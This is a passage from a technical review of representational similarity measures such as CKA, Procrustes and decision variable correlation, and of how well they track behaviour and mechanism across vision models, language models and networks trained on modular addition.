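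Accuracy alone does not prove that these networks still behaved alike. Two networks with accuracies of 85.9% and 85.4% could disagree on between 0.5% and 28.7% of inputs. The training penalised changes in the outputs, so the true figure is probably near the lower end, but a disagreement rate would have been better evidence. When the researchers plotted the last hidden layer of a network whose layers they had made more similar, part of one class had moved far away from all the others. The training produced the kind of shift that their theory describes, although it was not explicitly set up to do so.

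CKA can also be high where networks have little in common. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained normally on CIFAR-10, one trained on random labels, and one with no training. The early layers of all three had fairly high CKA, but their filters were very different, and classifiers trained on those layers differed in accuracy. The researchers don't call for abandoning CKA, since many of the changes they tested may be rare in practice, but they advise particular caution when the training procedure is unknown or differs between networks, as with pretrained models downloaded from the web.

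### What similarity scores say about decoding

Despite these failures, CKA has some connection to function. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) showed in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that it measures agreement between readouts, though not the readouts the networks actually use.

Suppose we want to predict a list of numbers z, one for each of n inputs, from a representation X with centred columns. We look for weights w that align the prediction Xw with z but keep the weights small. With a penalty proportional to the squared length of w, the best weights are proportional to Xᵀz, so the prediction is proportional to XXᵀz. From another representation Y of the same inputs, the prediction is proportional to YYᵀz. The agreement between the two predictions is their dot product,

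zᵀXXᵀYYᵀz

If the targets are random, with uncorrelated entries of equal variance, the average of this agreement is proportional to ‖YᵀX‖², the numerator of CKA. Dividing by each representation's agreement with itself gives CKA exactly. CKA therefore measures how well the best readouts from two networks agree, averaged over random targets. If we penalise the size of the prediction instead of the size of the weights, the same procedure gives the average squared canonical correlation.

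This explains why stretching one unit lowers CKA so much. A readout constrained to small weights will rely on the unit with the largest activations, because that unit needs only a small weight. After a tenfold stretch, nearly every prediction depends mainly on the stretched unit. The network's own readout compensates for the stretch, but the readout assumed in CKA does not.

Only a small part of CKA concerns the task itself. CKA averages over possible targets, which span 9,999 independent directions for 10,000 images after centring, while the scores for ten classes span at most ten. Suppose two networks each have 100 uncorrelated hidden units with equal variance. They share one unit, which carries all the information about the class, and their other 99 units are unrelated. If both readouts use only the shared unit in the same way, the networks give identical outputs, but their CKA is 0.01.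 Their average squared canonical correlation is also 0.01, so a measure unaffected by invertible linear maps does no better here.

Harvey and colleagues suggest that one could choose particular targets instead of averaging over random ones. In this example, using the shared unit as the target gives perfect agreement. A measure that uses the class labels as targets should therefore follow the networks' outputs more closely than CKA does, but it would capture less of everything else in the hidden layer.

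They also compared Procrustes distance with the average distance between the two readouts' predictions. If the Procrustes distance between suitably normalised representations is small, the readouts must make similar predictions on average. The converse depends on the participation ratio of the difference between the two normalised similarity matrices. Their formula gives the following ranges when the average squared distance between predictions is 0.01:

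| Participation ratio of the difference | Possible Procrustes distance |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 to 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.52 to 1.00 |

When the difference between two representations is spread over many dimensions, their shapes can be clearly different even though a typical readout gives nearly the same predictions from both. Procrustes distance is therefore the stricter measure, which may put it at a disadvantage in a test that rewards a measure only for detecting differences that affect the outputs. Harvey and colleagues limit their results to linear regression and leave classifiers to future work.

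Their framework also suggests a way to separate the representation from the readout in grounding by prediction. One can fit a new readout to every representation by the same method, instead of using each network's own outputs. With ridge regression, which penalises the squared weights, the new outputs for the fitted inputs depend only on the targets and the similarity matrix. Any difference between the new outputs must then come from the representations, and rotating a hidden layer no longer changes the outputs. Ding and colleagues took a similar approach when they trained classifiers on the layers of BERT. However, the new outputs show what a readout could extract from a network, which may differ from what the network does. The networks with readouts W2 and −W2 would have identical new outputs, although the original networks give opposite answers.

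## How well internal similarity tracks behaviour across different kinds of model

Networks built and trained in different ways differ more, both internally and in their answers, than networks that differ only in random seed. This makes a link between internal similarity and behaviour easier to detect but harder to interpret. Two networks may be alike in both respects because they are equally accurate, learned from the same data or come from the same developer, even if the similarity measure picks up nothing that affects their answers.

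### Trained and untrained vision models

*Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 vision models on 20 image sets. The models included convolutional networks, vision transformers and untrained versions of four architectures. Seventeen of the sets used 16 ImageNet categories, mostly with altered images such as sketches and silhouettes, and the other three contained textures, flowers and faces. The researchers trained a new linear readout on each model's activations and compared the readouts' answers on held-out images, so the results don't describe the models' own readouts.

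The researchers scored each pair of models on eight internal measures and nine behavioural ones, then correlated internal similarity with average behavioural similarity. Procrustes had the highest average correlation, 0.70, followed by CKA with 0.66 and RSA with 0.53. The average was 0.30 for linear predictivity, which uses regression to predict one network's units from the other's, and 0.22 for CCA.

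To find out which groups of models a measure separates, Bo and colleagues calculated

d′ = (mean similarity within a group − mean similarity between groups) / √[(variance within + variance between)/2]

To measure the effect of training, the researchers compared pairs of two trained models with pairs of one trained and one untrained model. Every behavioural measure separated these pairs with a d′ of at least 1.68, but none exceeded 0.61 when separating convolutional networks from transformers. Procrustes also separated trained from untrained models very clearly. Soft matching, which pairs up individual units, was the best internal measure at separating architectures, with a d′ of 1.61. The researchers prefer Procrustes and CKA to linear predictivity because those two measures draw the same distinctions as the behavioural ones.

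However, the untrained models could produce most of this result on their own. Suppose half of the pairs contain two trained models, half contain one trained and one untrained model, and internal and behavioural similarity are unrelated within each half. The difference between the halves still creates a correlation of

r = d′₁d′₂ / √[(4 + d′₁²)(4 + d′₂²)]

where d′₁ belongs to the internal measure and d′₂ to the behavioural one. The table uses values of d′₂ from 1.68 to 3.

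| Internal measure | d′, trained against untrained | Correlation from this split alone | Reported correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 3.73 | 0.57 to 0.73 | 0.70 |
| CCA | 0.57 | 0.18 to 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.55 | 0.17 to 0.22 | 0.30 |

The study is therefore good evidence that Procrustes can tell trained models from untrained ones, but weak evidence that it ranks trained models by how similarly they behave. Repeating the correlation with only trained models would test the ranking. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on coarse distinctions and did not fully explore finer ones, such as small changes to an architecture.

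CCA may also have been at a disadvantage. Most of the layers had between 768 and 4,096 units, while the image sets contained between 160 and 1,500 images. Unless the researchers first reduced the number of dimensions, the problem with wide layers that Kornblith and colleagues described could have affected many comparisons.

The behavioural measures agreed with one another more (average correlation 0.85) than the internal measures did (0.58). Part of the agreement among the behavioural measures follows from their definitions. Five of the nine are calculated from the same record of right and wrong answers. Two of those five are equivalent, because the Hamming distance counts the images on which exactly one model is right, and the "agreement score" is 1 minus twice the share of such images.

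How well internal similarity tracks behaviour also depends on the images. Ciernik, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, measured CKA between 64 trained vision models on 23 image sets and compared it with the models' differences in task performance. The two correlated strongly on sets confined to one domain of natural images, but the correlation varied widely on sets that mixed domains and was consistently low on specialised sets. Models trained on images without labels kept their relative similarities from one image set to another more reliably than models trained on class labels or on images paired with text. Architecture and size affected this consistency less than the training method did.

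A difference in performance is a crude measure of how differently two models behave, since equally accurate models can still disagree often. Where CKA correlates with performance differences, it may only reflect which models are equally capable.

### Training methods and shared errors

Comparing only models of similar accuracy is one way to rule out accuracy as an explanation. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) studied 82 image classifiers and limited most of their analysis to those with 74% to 78% accuracy on ImageNet. They compared a standard 50-layer ResNet with models that differed from it in starting weights, settings such as the learning rate, architecture, training objective or training data.

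Their measure, error inconsistency, is the share of images on which exactly one of the two models is right. With similar accuracies it converts directly into κ. For two models with 76% accuracy,

κ = 1 − (error inconsistency)/0.365

so an inconsistency of 15% gives a κ of 0.59 and one of 20% gives 0.45. Inconsistency rose in the order listed above, from new starting weights to new training data. The models with the highest values tended to have both a different objective and different data, so the experiment can't fully separate these two causes.

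The most different model was ALIGN, which learned from images paired with text. ALIGN had 75.5% accuracy and the ResNet had 76.5%, but averaging their predictions raised accuracy to 83.4%. If the averaged prediction is right only on images where at least one model is right, then exactly one model is right on at least 14.8% of images, and their κ is at most 0.59. A version of CLIP was better than the ResNet on classes of human-made objects and worse on classes from nature.

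Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared the hidden layers without using CKA. They pooled units from the ResNet and a second model, selected the most diverse ones, and counted how many a linear classifier needed for 76% accuracy.

| How the second model differs | Units needed |
|---|---|
| Starting weights | 2,304 |
| Training settings | 2,057 |
| Architecture | 1,392 |
| Training data | 512 |

Models whose errors overlapped less therefore also had features that complemented each other better. This is evidence that internal and behavioural differences are linked in a way that accuracy doesn't explain. But the comparison is between categories of models, all measured against one type of ResNet, so it doesn't show that internal similarity predicts shared errors for individual pairs of models.

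Later work supports the emphasis on data and objectives. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues found that changing a ResNet's training data altered its errors more than switching to another architecture did. Ciernik and colleagues found that objectives mattered more than architecture for how consistent internal similarity was. Whether data and objectives still matter more than architecture is less certain for today's models, because Geirhos and colleagues treated training on web-scale data as the exception.

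### Correlating decision values

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, proposed a measure that uses hidden layers but keeps only what bears on a decision. To compare two systems on cats and dogs, they reduce each representation to its 25 largest principal components and find the direction that best separates the two classes. An image's position along this direction is its decision value, v, which shows how strongly the representation favours one class over the other. Decision variable correlation (DVC) is then

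DVC = correlation between v_A(x) and v_B(x) over the images x of one class

averaged over both classes and over all pairs of classes. Computing it within a class is important. Any two accurate systems give cats and dogs different values, so pooling the classes would produce a high correlation even if the systems found different cats difficult.

Noise lowers the correlation, especially with recordings from a limited number of neurons. The researchers correct for this by splitting each system's units into two halves and calculating decision values from each half:

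corrected DVC = r_cross / √(r_A × r_B)

Here r_cross is the geometric mean of the four correlations between a half of A and a half of B, r_A is the correlation between the two halves of A, and r_B is the correlation between the two halves of B. If r_cross is 0.4, r_A is 0.8 and r_B is 0.5, the corrected DVC is 0.63.

κ depends on where each system draws the line between classes, but DVC does not. If B needs stronger evidence than A before it answers "cat", the two will give different answers to some images, and κ falls even if their decision values are identical. Conversely, a shared preference for answering "cat" can raise κ without making the decision values more alike.

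CKA differs from DVC because it compares the whole representation. In the earlier example of two networks that share only one of 100 hidden units, CKA was 0.01. If that unit carries all the information about the class, the best separating direction runs along it in both networks, and DVC is 1. DVC can miss the shared unit, however, because first reducing the representation to 25 components may discard a unit that matters for the decision but varies little. Qian and colleagues obtained the same main result with 10 and 50 components.

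They applied DVC to image classifiers and to recordings from two macaque monkeys. The monkeys had viewed 3,200 images from eight categories while electrodes recorded 100 neurons in each animal, from visual areas V4 and IT.

| Comparison | Average DVC |
|---|---|
| The two monkeys | 0.57 |
| Monkeys and 43 networks trained on ImageNet | 0.29 |
| Monkeys and 9 adversarially trained networks | 0.27 |
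| Monkeys and 13 networks trained on larger data sets | 0.24 |
| Adversarially trained networks with one another | 0.69 |

Pairs of ordinary ImageNet networks were about as similar to each other as the two monkeys were, and networks from the same family were more similar than those from different families. Among the 43 networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have decision values less similar to the monkeys', with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and similarity. The correlation was −0.84 for a monkey from another data set.

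These results seem to conflict with the 2020 study by Geirhos and colleagues, in which pairs of networks shared far more errors than pairs of people. Qian and colleagues calculated κ on the monkey data by fitting a classifier to each representation. Average κ was 0.23 between networks, 0.22 between the monkeys, and 0.13 between networks and monkeys. Qian and colleagues attribute the 2020 study's low κ between networks and people partly to the gap in accuracy. They attribute its high κ between networks partly to its averaging of ImageNet probabilities within 16 categories, which biased the networks' answers towards certain categories on edge images. Fitting a new classifier to the same networks raised their accuracy and lowered the κ between them.

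The high κ in 2020 therefore came partly from a shared bias in the readout. The original values still describe how the networks behave with that readout. But κ between two networks can change substantially while their hidden layers stay the same, which weakens any correlation between κ and internal similarity.

DVC does not measure behaviour. The monkeys viewed the images passively, so their "decisions" come from a classifier that the researchers fitted. DVC and κ correlated strongly across pairs of networks on the monkey data, but both used linear classifiers fitted to the same layers, so some correlation is expected. The images may also have been too simple, since decision values computed from raw pixels had a DVC of 0.15 with one monkey and 0.20 with the other.

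### Cooperation between language models

*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) tested whether internal similarity predicts how well two language models work together. The study used 23 models from eight families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. This gave 276 pairs, including each model paired with itself.

For each pair of models, the researchers fed both the same texts, recorded the activations at the last token, and calculated CKA between every layer of one model and every layer of the other. They averaged these values to get the pair's similarity, which ranged from 0.106 to 0.92. This average also depends on how much a model's own layers resemble one another, so even identical models score below 1. The researchers got similar results when they matched each layer with its closest counterpart, a method that gives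 identical models a score of 1.

The pairs played four games. In word guessing, one model gives a one-word hint and the other guesses the secret word. In the public good game, players contribute money to a pot that grows by 30% and is then split equally. In divide-a-dollar, both players name a share and receive it only if the shares total at most a dollar. In the Keynesian Beauty Contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and scores more the closer that number is to two-thirds of the average.

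To allow for some models being better players than others, Potter and colleagues fitted a regression with a separate effect for each model:

outcome = α + β × CKA + effect of model i + effect of model j + error

In three of the games they added the gap between the two players' choices, to test whether similar behaviour explained the result.

| Game | Rise in outcome as CKA goes from 0 to 1 | p-value of CKA, allowing for the gap in choices | p-value of the gap |
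|---|---|---|---|
| Word guessing | 88.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Public good | 34.8% | below 0.001 | 0.086 |
| Divide-a-dollar | 29.9% | below 0.001 | 0.281 |
| Keynesian Beauty Contest | 4.5% | 0.178 | below 0.001 |

In the Beauty Contest, the gap between the players' choices predicted the score and CKA no longer did. The researchers attribute this to the game having a single equilibrium, in which both players choose 0. The scoring rule may also explain it, because a large gap directly lowers the total score. If both players choose 20, each scores 93.3. If one chooses 40 and the other 0, the average is still 20, but they score 73.3 and 86.7.

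The other two games have no such rule. Two players who both demand 60 cents behave identically and receive nothing, while players who demand 70 and 30 cents share the full dollar. In the public good game, the players' combined wealth depends only on their total contribution. The gap was therefore unlikely to predict these outcomes, and controlling for it does little to rule out a behavioural explanation. A stronger test would control for how often two models give the same answers to the same prompts.

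Pairs of similar models also produced less varied writing. In four creative tasks, both models brainstormed, read each other's ideas and then wrote a text. For haiku, moving from a CKA of 0 to 1 reduced the number of distinct poems among ten samples by 3.4. Quality showed no clear trend. When a model's partner was similar, the text it wrote after joint brainstorming was also closer to what it wrote alone. A simple explanation is that a similar partner suggests similar ideas. If so, internal similarity would be linked to lower novelty through similar outputs.

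### Shared errors in language models

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) address more directly whether internally similar language models make the same mistakes, which neither cooperation nor novelty shows. They gave 800 questions on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions to 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and calculated CKA separately for different groups of questions.

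| Questions on which a pair of models | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| gave the same answer | 0.906 |
| gave different answers | 0.951 |
| were both right | 0.897 |
| were one right, one wrong | 0.935 |
| were both wrong | 0.959 |

Internal similarity was thus higher where the models disagreed. It was also higher on questions that few models solved (0.897) than on questions that most solved (0.830). The gap was about the same when the researchers added two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. Usama and Chang suggest that hard questions make the models spread their attention more evenly over the text, which makes their representations more alike.

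This result is compatible with a positive correlation across pairs, because grounding by prediction compares different pairs on a fixed set of questions, while the table compares the same pairs on different groups of questions. The groups also vary in size, which affects the chance level of CKA. The five questions that every model solved had a CKA of 0.912, which the researchers attribute partly to the small sample.

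The mix of subjects also matters. Hard questions had a higher CKA than easy ones by 0.110 in science, 0.084 for misconceptions and only 0.007 for common sense, but a lower CKA by 0.122 in mathematics. These four differences average 0.02, much less than the 0.067 in the pooled data. Some of the recorded mistakes may also not be real. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 scored 51.0%, lower than the 1.5-billion version's 55.0%, possibly because the scoring missed correct answers in an unexpected format.

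A more robust finding is that pairs of randomly initialised language models had a higher average CKA (0.864) than pairs of trained ones (0.612). A high CKA between language models can therefore reflect their architecture and the input text, and it isn't evidence of shared behaviour without a comparison with untrained models.

A single similarity score can also hide differences in how models represent similar sentences. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 models using a version of RSA that can give more weight to sentences with similar representations. On ordinary web text, the correlation was about 0.53 across all pairs of sentences, but about 0.10 when each sentence's neighbourhood contained 0.5% of the others. If mistakes depend on fine distinctions, a global measure such as CKA may miss the differences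 that cause them. Testing this would require comparing local similarity with the models' answers.

### Capability, size and family

The main alternative explanation for all these links is a common cause. If z measures how alike two models are in capability or origin, the correlation between internal similarity x and behavioural similarity y that remains after allowing for z is

r(xy·z) = [r(xy) − r(xz)·r(yz)] / √[(1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²)]

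A strong raw correlation can become weak once researchers control for a shared cause. If x and y correlate at 0.70 and each correlates with z at 0.80, controlling for z reduces the correlation between x and y to 0.17.

| Study | Control for capability | Control for size, family or training |
|---|---|---|
| Bo and colleagues | Only within some behavioural measures, such as κ | None in the main correlations |
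| Ciernik and colleagues | None, since performance gaps are the outcome | Groups models by objective, data, architecture and size |
| Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues | Accuracy between 74% and 78% | Varies training deliberately |
| Potter and colleagues | Gap in scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test | Family, tokenizer, size and identical pairs |
| Usama and Chang | Same pairs throughout, but different questions | Same pairs throughout |

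Potter and colleagues have the most thorough controls. CKA still predicted cooperation and novelty after they controlled for the MMLU gap and, in a separate analysis, for the factors in the last column. In that second analysis, predicted cooperation rose by 0.06 standard deviations from the lowest CKA to the highest. This is small, unless large differences between the games inflated the standard deviation. They also note that they could not directly measure how much training data two models shared. CKA may predict cooperation because it reflects this overlap, in which case the representations may not be what makes the models cooperate.

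In Kim and colleagues' regressions, accuracy and shared features such as developer and architecture accounted for 34% to 62% of the variation in how often two models chose the same wrong answer. Some pairs were plainly related. For example, Llama 3.2 90B, which can process images, and the text-only Llama 3.1 70B gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong. A representational measure that only grouped models by developer would predict many shared errors, but no better than a list of each model's developer.

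None of the studies in the table tests whether CKA, or any similar measure, predicts agreement on individual answers across pairs of trained models when accuracy and family are both held fixed. Such a test could be too strict. Shared training may give models from one family similar representations, which lead them to make the same mistakes, and controlling for family would remove that effect along with the confound. Training models with known amounts of shared data, and comparing pairs with equal accuracy, would separate the effect from the confound better than adding more controls to a collection of existing models.

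## Behavioural equivalence and sameness of mechanism

When researchers find that separately trained networks resemble one another, they often call what the networks have learned universal. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, note that the field has often not specified what kind of similarity this means. It could mean behavioural equivalence, where the networks give the same outputs for the same inputs. It could also mean that their hidden layers have similar representations, as scored by a chosen measure, or that the networks are mechanistically the same, reaching their outputs by the same computation.

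Evidence that two networks have the same outputs is not automatically evidence that they have the same representations or perform the same computation. Braun and colleagues proved that networks with the same outputs can have different representations. Networks with identical hidden layers can also give opposite answers if their readouts differ. A claim that two networks perform the same computation also needs to specify a level of description. If we swap units 17 and 300 of a network, along with their weights, each unit now does what the other did before, but few people would say that the network has a new mechanism.

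### Sorting algorithms and lookup tables

Geirhos and colleagues use two sorting algorithms to show that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Quicksort picks one item, puts smaller items before it and larger ones after it, and repeats this within each part. Mergesort splits the list in half, sorts each half, and merges them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. Both return the same sorted list for any list of numbers, so comparing their outputs cannot reveal which algorithm was used.

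Quicksort and Mergesort produce the same sorted list, but counting their comparisons can tell them apart. Given 1,024 numbers that are already in order, a simple Quicksort that always picks the first item as its pivot makes 523,776 comparisons, while Mergesort makes 5,120. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Computation and Cognition* (1984), called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm built from the same basic operations. He regarded response times as one source of evidence for strong equivalence, but they are little help with an ordinary image classifier, which performs the same number of operations on every image.

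Behavioural equivalence also depends on what counts as an output. When sorting personal records by surname, Mergesort keeps two people called Smith in their original order, while common versions of Quicksort may swap them. Someone who reads only the surnames will miss this difference, just as a comparison of hard predictions misses differences in soft predictions.

The philosopher Ned Block described a more extreme case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). His imaginary machine stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. It can hold such a conversation as well as a person can, but it only looks up replies, and Block argued that it has no intelligence of its own. We can build a similar table for a classifier by storing its probabilities for every image in a test set of any size. The table and the classifier then have a disagreement rate and a JSD of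 0, and a κ of 1 if the classifier makes at least one mistake.

This argument shows that such a table is logically possible, but a trained network is unlikely to be one. There are 256 to the power of 150,528 possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, far too many for any network to store. A table completed before anyone chose the test images would also fail on new ones. Agreement on new inputs is therefore good evidence against stored answers, but it doesn't rule out a different algorithm that works equally well on them.

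### What shared errors rule out

Errors are better evidence of method than correct answers are, because every competent method produces the correct answers but there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose a pupil always subtracts the smaller digit in a column from the larger one, and so writes 52 − 17 = 45 and 83 − 36 = 53. If a second pupil gives the same wrong answers to twenty such problems, the two are almost certainly following the same faulty rule.

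Unusual inputs also help, because they separate methods that agree on ordinary ones. Geirhos and colleagues compare their altered images to the artificial bars that neuroscientists used to discover how certain cells in the visual system respond. Agreement is even stronger evidence if a deliberate search finds no inputs on which the methods disagree.

But even perfect agreement on errors doesn't fully determine the mechanism. The errors identify the function the pupils compute, including its faults, but one pupil may work from left to right and the other from right to left. Since their rule never borrows from the next column, the order can't affect any answer.

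Geirhos and colleagues also argue that a κ of zero implies different strategies. This holds only if the strategy causes the errors. Two pupils who use the same correct method of subtraction, but each make a random slip on 5% of problems, have an expected κ of zero. To check for random slips in people, or in language models that sample their answers, one can repeat the test and see whether each makes the same errors again. A deterministic classifier always repeats its errors, so the closest equivalent is to retrain it with a new seed.

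### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

One can test how well behaviour identifies a model in practice by generating data from a known model. Avitan and Golan (2025) did this with 20 vision models in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, using a data set in which people had seen three photographs at a time and picked the odd one out. A model predicts the choice from how similar its representations of the three images are. Softmax turns the similarities of the three pairs into probabilities, and each pair's probability is the chance that the model picks the remaining image. For example, at a temperature of 1, if the similarity is 2 for a cat and a dog, 1 for the cat and a truck, and 0 for the dog and the truck, the model picks the truck with a probability of 0.67.

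The researchers multiplied each model's final representation by a matrix W, fitted to about 4.5 million human choices, before calculating the similarities. For a layer with 1,000 units, W contains a million adjustable numbers. With this much freedom, several models predicted people almost as well as the variability of human answers allows, and no single model was significantly better than all the others.

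The researchers then used each fitted model to generate artificial choices, as variable as people's, and fitted all 20 models to these choices from scratch. If behaviour identifies the model, the model that generated the choices should predict new choices best. With a few thousand choices for fitting, this happened in less than 20% of simulations, compared with 5% for guessing. It happened in less than half with 100,000 choices and in less than 80% with 4.2 million. The errors were also systematic, since one version of CLIP often best predicted the choices that other models had generated.

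Even broad categories were hard to recover. With 4.2 million choices and a larger set of 30 models, the best predictor had the right type of training objective in 73.7% of simulations and the right type of architecture in 70.3%. Limiting every model to 500 principal components, which gave each W the same size, did not help. Models were especially hard to identify when W had changed their representations the most. Less flexible fitting made the models easier to tell apart but worse at predicting people's choices.

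These results apply to any comparison that first fits a model to behaviour. They don't carry over directly to disagreement rates or κ, which involve no fitting, and Avitan and Golan consider a high score by chance unlikely without fitting. The test was easier in one respect than comparing networks with people, because the candidates always included the correct model, which is almost certainly not true when researchers make that comparison.

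### Two ways to add on a circle

Modular addition is a good test case because researchers have examined both the behaviour and the mechanism of networks that perform it. Sums wrap around as hours do on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers from 0 to 58 and return the remainder after division by 59. There are only 3,481 possible inputs, so one can check behavioural equivalence on every one.

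Zhong and colleagues describe two algorithms that both start by placing the numbers around a circle. One of them, the Clock, adds the angles of the two numbers. On a 12-hour face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. The sum is 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, the position of 1. To add angles, the network has to multiply coordinates, since cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. A transformer can do this with attention, the mechanism that sets how much each input contributes.

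The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers instead. For 10 and 3, the midpoint lies 0.26 from the centre, in the direction of 15 degrees. For 0 and 1, it lies 0.97 from the centre in the same direction. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. This requires only addition and absolute values, which ReLU units can compute.

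If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the algorithms give candidate answer c these scores:

Clock: cos[w(a + b − c)]

Pizza: |cos[w(a − b)/2]| × cos[w(a + b − c)]

The additional factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. The table shows the correct answer's score on a 12-hour face, and its probability if we multiply all scores by 10 and then apply softmax.

| Sum | Clock score | Pizza score | Clock probability | Pizza probability |
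|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| 4 + 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.08 |

In the last row, the two numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre and the Pizza cannot determine the answer. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, and the trained networks combined several circles that placed the numbers in different orders. Zhong and colleagues compared a network with fixed attention, which always weighted both inputs equally, to one whose attention could vary.

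| | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy using only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |
| Gradient symmetry | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Gradient symmetry measures how similarly the scores respond to small changes in the first and second inputs. Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's score varies among input pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the network with fixed attention used the Pizza algorithm and the other network used the Clock algorithm. In the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in scores from a single circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

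These two networks make identical hard predictions on every possible input. Their disagreement rate is 0, and κ is undefined because neither makes an error. But their soft predictions differ, so the outputs contain evidence of how each network works. Zhong and colleagues treat the factor |cos[w(a − b)/2]| as the defining feature of the Pizza, rather than the circuit that produces it. "Pizza" therefore partly describes behaviour, and networks with different circuits can share the label.

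### One algorithm at a higher level

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm, which they relate to the Chinese remainder theorem. According to this theorem, remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each circle in the network narrows down the answer in a similar way, by assigning high scores to a group of numbers that lie close together on that circle. Only the correct answer scores highly on every circle.

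Under the Clock formula, using several circles widens the margin between the correct answer and the best wrong answer. With one circle of 59 numbers, the correct answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.994. With the three main circles of Zhong and colleagues' fixed-attention network, the total scores would be 3 and 1.94. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles needed for a good margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus (here 59), and the networks they trained followed this pattern.

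They also fitted simple wave functions to the units of networks with one to four hidden layers. Replacing the units with these functions preserved accuracy over a wide range of training settings. When the modulus was 66, which has several divisors, the networks tended to use circles on which the theorem's exact groups appear. This is good evidence for a common strategy, though part of the claim follows from its definitions. Any wave-shaped unit satisfies the theorem about groups of nearby numbers, according to the paper's appendix. The claim still excludes some ways of adding perfectly, such as a lookup table with 3,481 entries. Some of the networks Zhong and colleagues trained may also be exceptions, since only 34% of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles.

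In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), an overlapping team went further, arguing that the two kinds of network hardly differ even at a lower level and that the pure Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They examined the inputs to the first layer of ReLU units in the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. For units that used the same circle, two principal components explained over 99% of the variation in both networks, and the points formed a filled disc. One would expect a disc if the networks added the two positions, whereas adding angles would have placed the points on the circle's edge.

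They then trained 703 networks of each type and recorded which pair of numbers activated each unit most. The two kinds of attention gave very similar distributions, with an MMD of about 0.02 to 0.03. The MMD was much larger, 0.17 to 0.21, between either of them and a third design, which received the two numbers side by side instead of added together. The third design produced a torus, the surface of a ring, rather than a disc.

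However, the appendix contains evidence that the two kinds of network still differ. The MMD between networks with the two kinds of attention was 0.78 for gradient symmetry and 0.21 for distance irrelevance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues emphasise that neither measure classifies every network correctly, but the networks can still differ clearly on average. They also report that some first-layer units in networks with ordinary attention respond directly to the sum of the inputs, which requires some multiplication. Most likely, both kinds of network mainly add positions, and ordinary attention contributes a limited amount of the multiplication that the Clock describes.

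Whether the networks match therefore depends on what one compares:

| What one compares | Do the two networks match? |
|---|---|
| Answers to all 3,481 sums | Yes |
| Scores of the correct answers | No, they depend on a − b mainly with fixed attention |
| Circles used | Not necessarily, even between two seeds |
| Shape of early activations for one circle | Almost exactly, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
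| Overall strategy | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues |

The third row creates a problem for representational similarity measures. Suppose two networks use the same algorithm and each has three equally strong circles. If they share all three, linear CKA is 1, and if they share none, it is 0. With 59 numbers, there are 29 possible circles. Two networks that picked three at random would share 0.31 circles on average, for an average CKA of only 0.10. McCracken and colleagues still recognise the common structure because they renumber the inputs for each circle before comparing units. CKA can't do this, since it compares responses to the same inputs.

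Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also count the disc and the torus as the same kind of representation, because a linear projection turns the torus into the disc. The CKA between ideal versions of the two shapes is 0.71. But the projection loses information, because on a face with an even number of positions it sends every pair of opposite numbers to the centre, while the torus keeps these pairs distinct. Whether two such representations count as the same depends on the level of description we choose, so further measurements won't settle it.

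### How many explanations fit one network

Comparing the mechanisms of two networks would be simpler if each network had only one correct explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is true, using networks small enough for an exhaustive search. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler logical operations in several ways. One way is to check that at least one input is true but not both. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

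The researchers searched for explanations in two ways. In the first search, they looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and then for logical operations that match the activity of each unit in the circuit. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, about 45,500 in total. In the second search, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that could carry each algorithm's intermediate results. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

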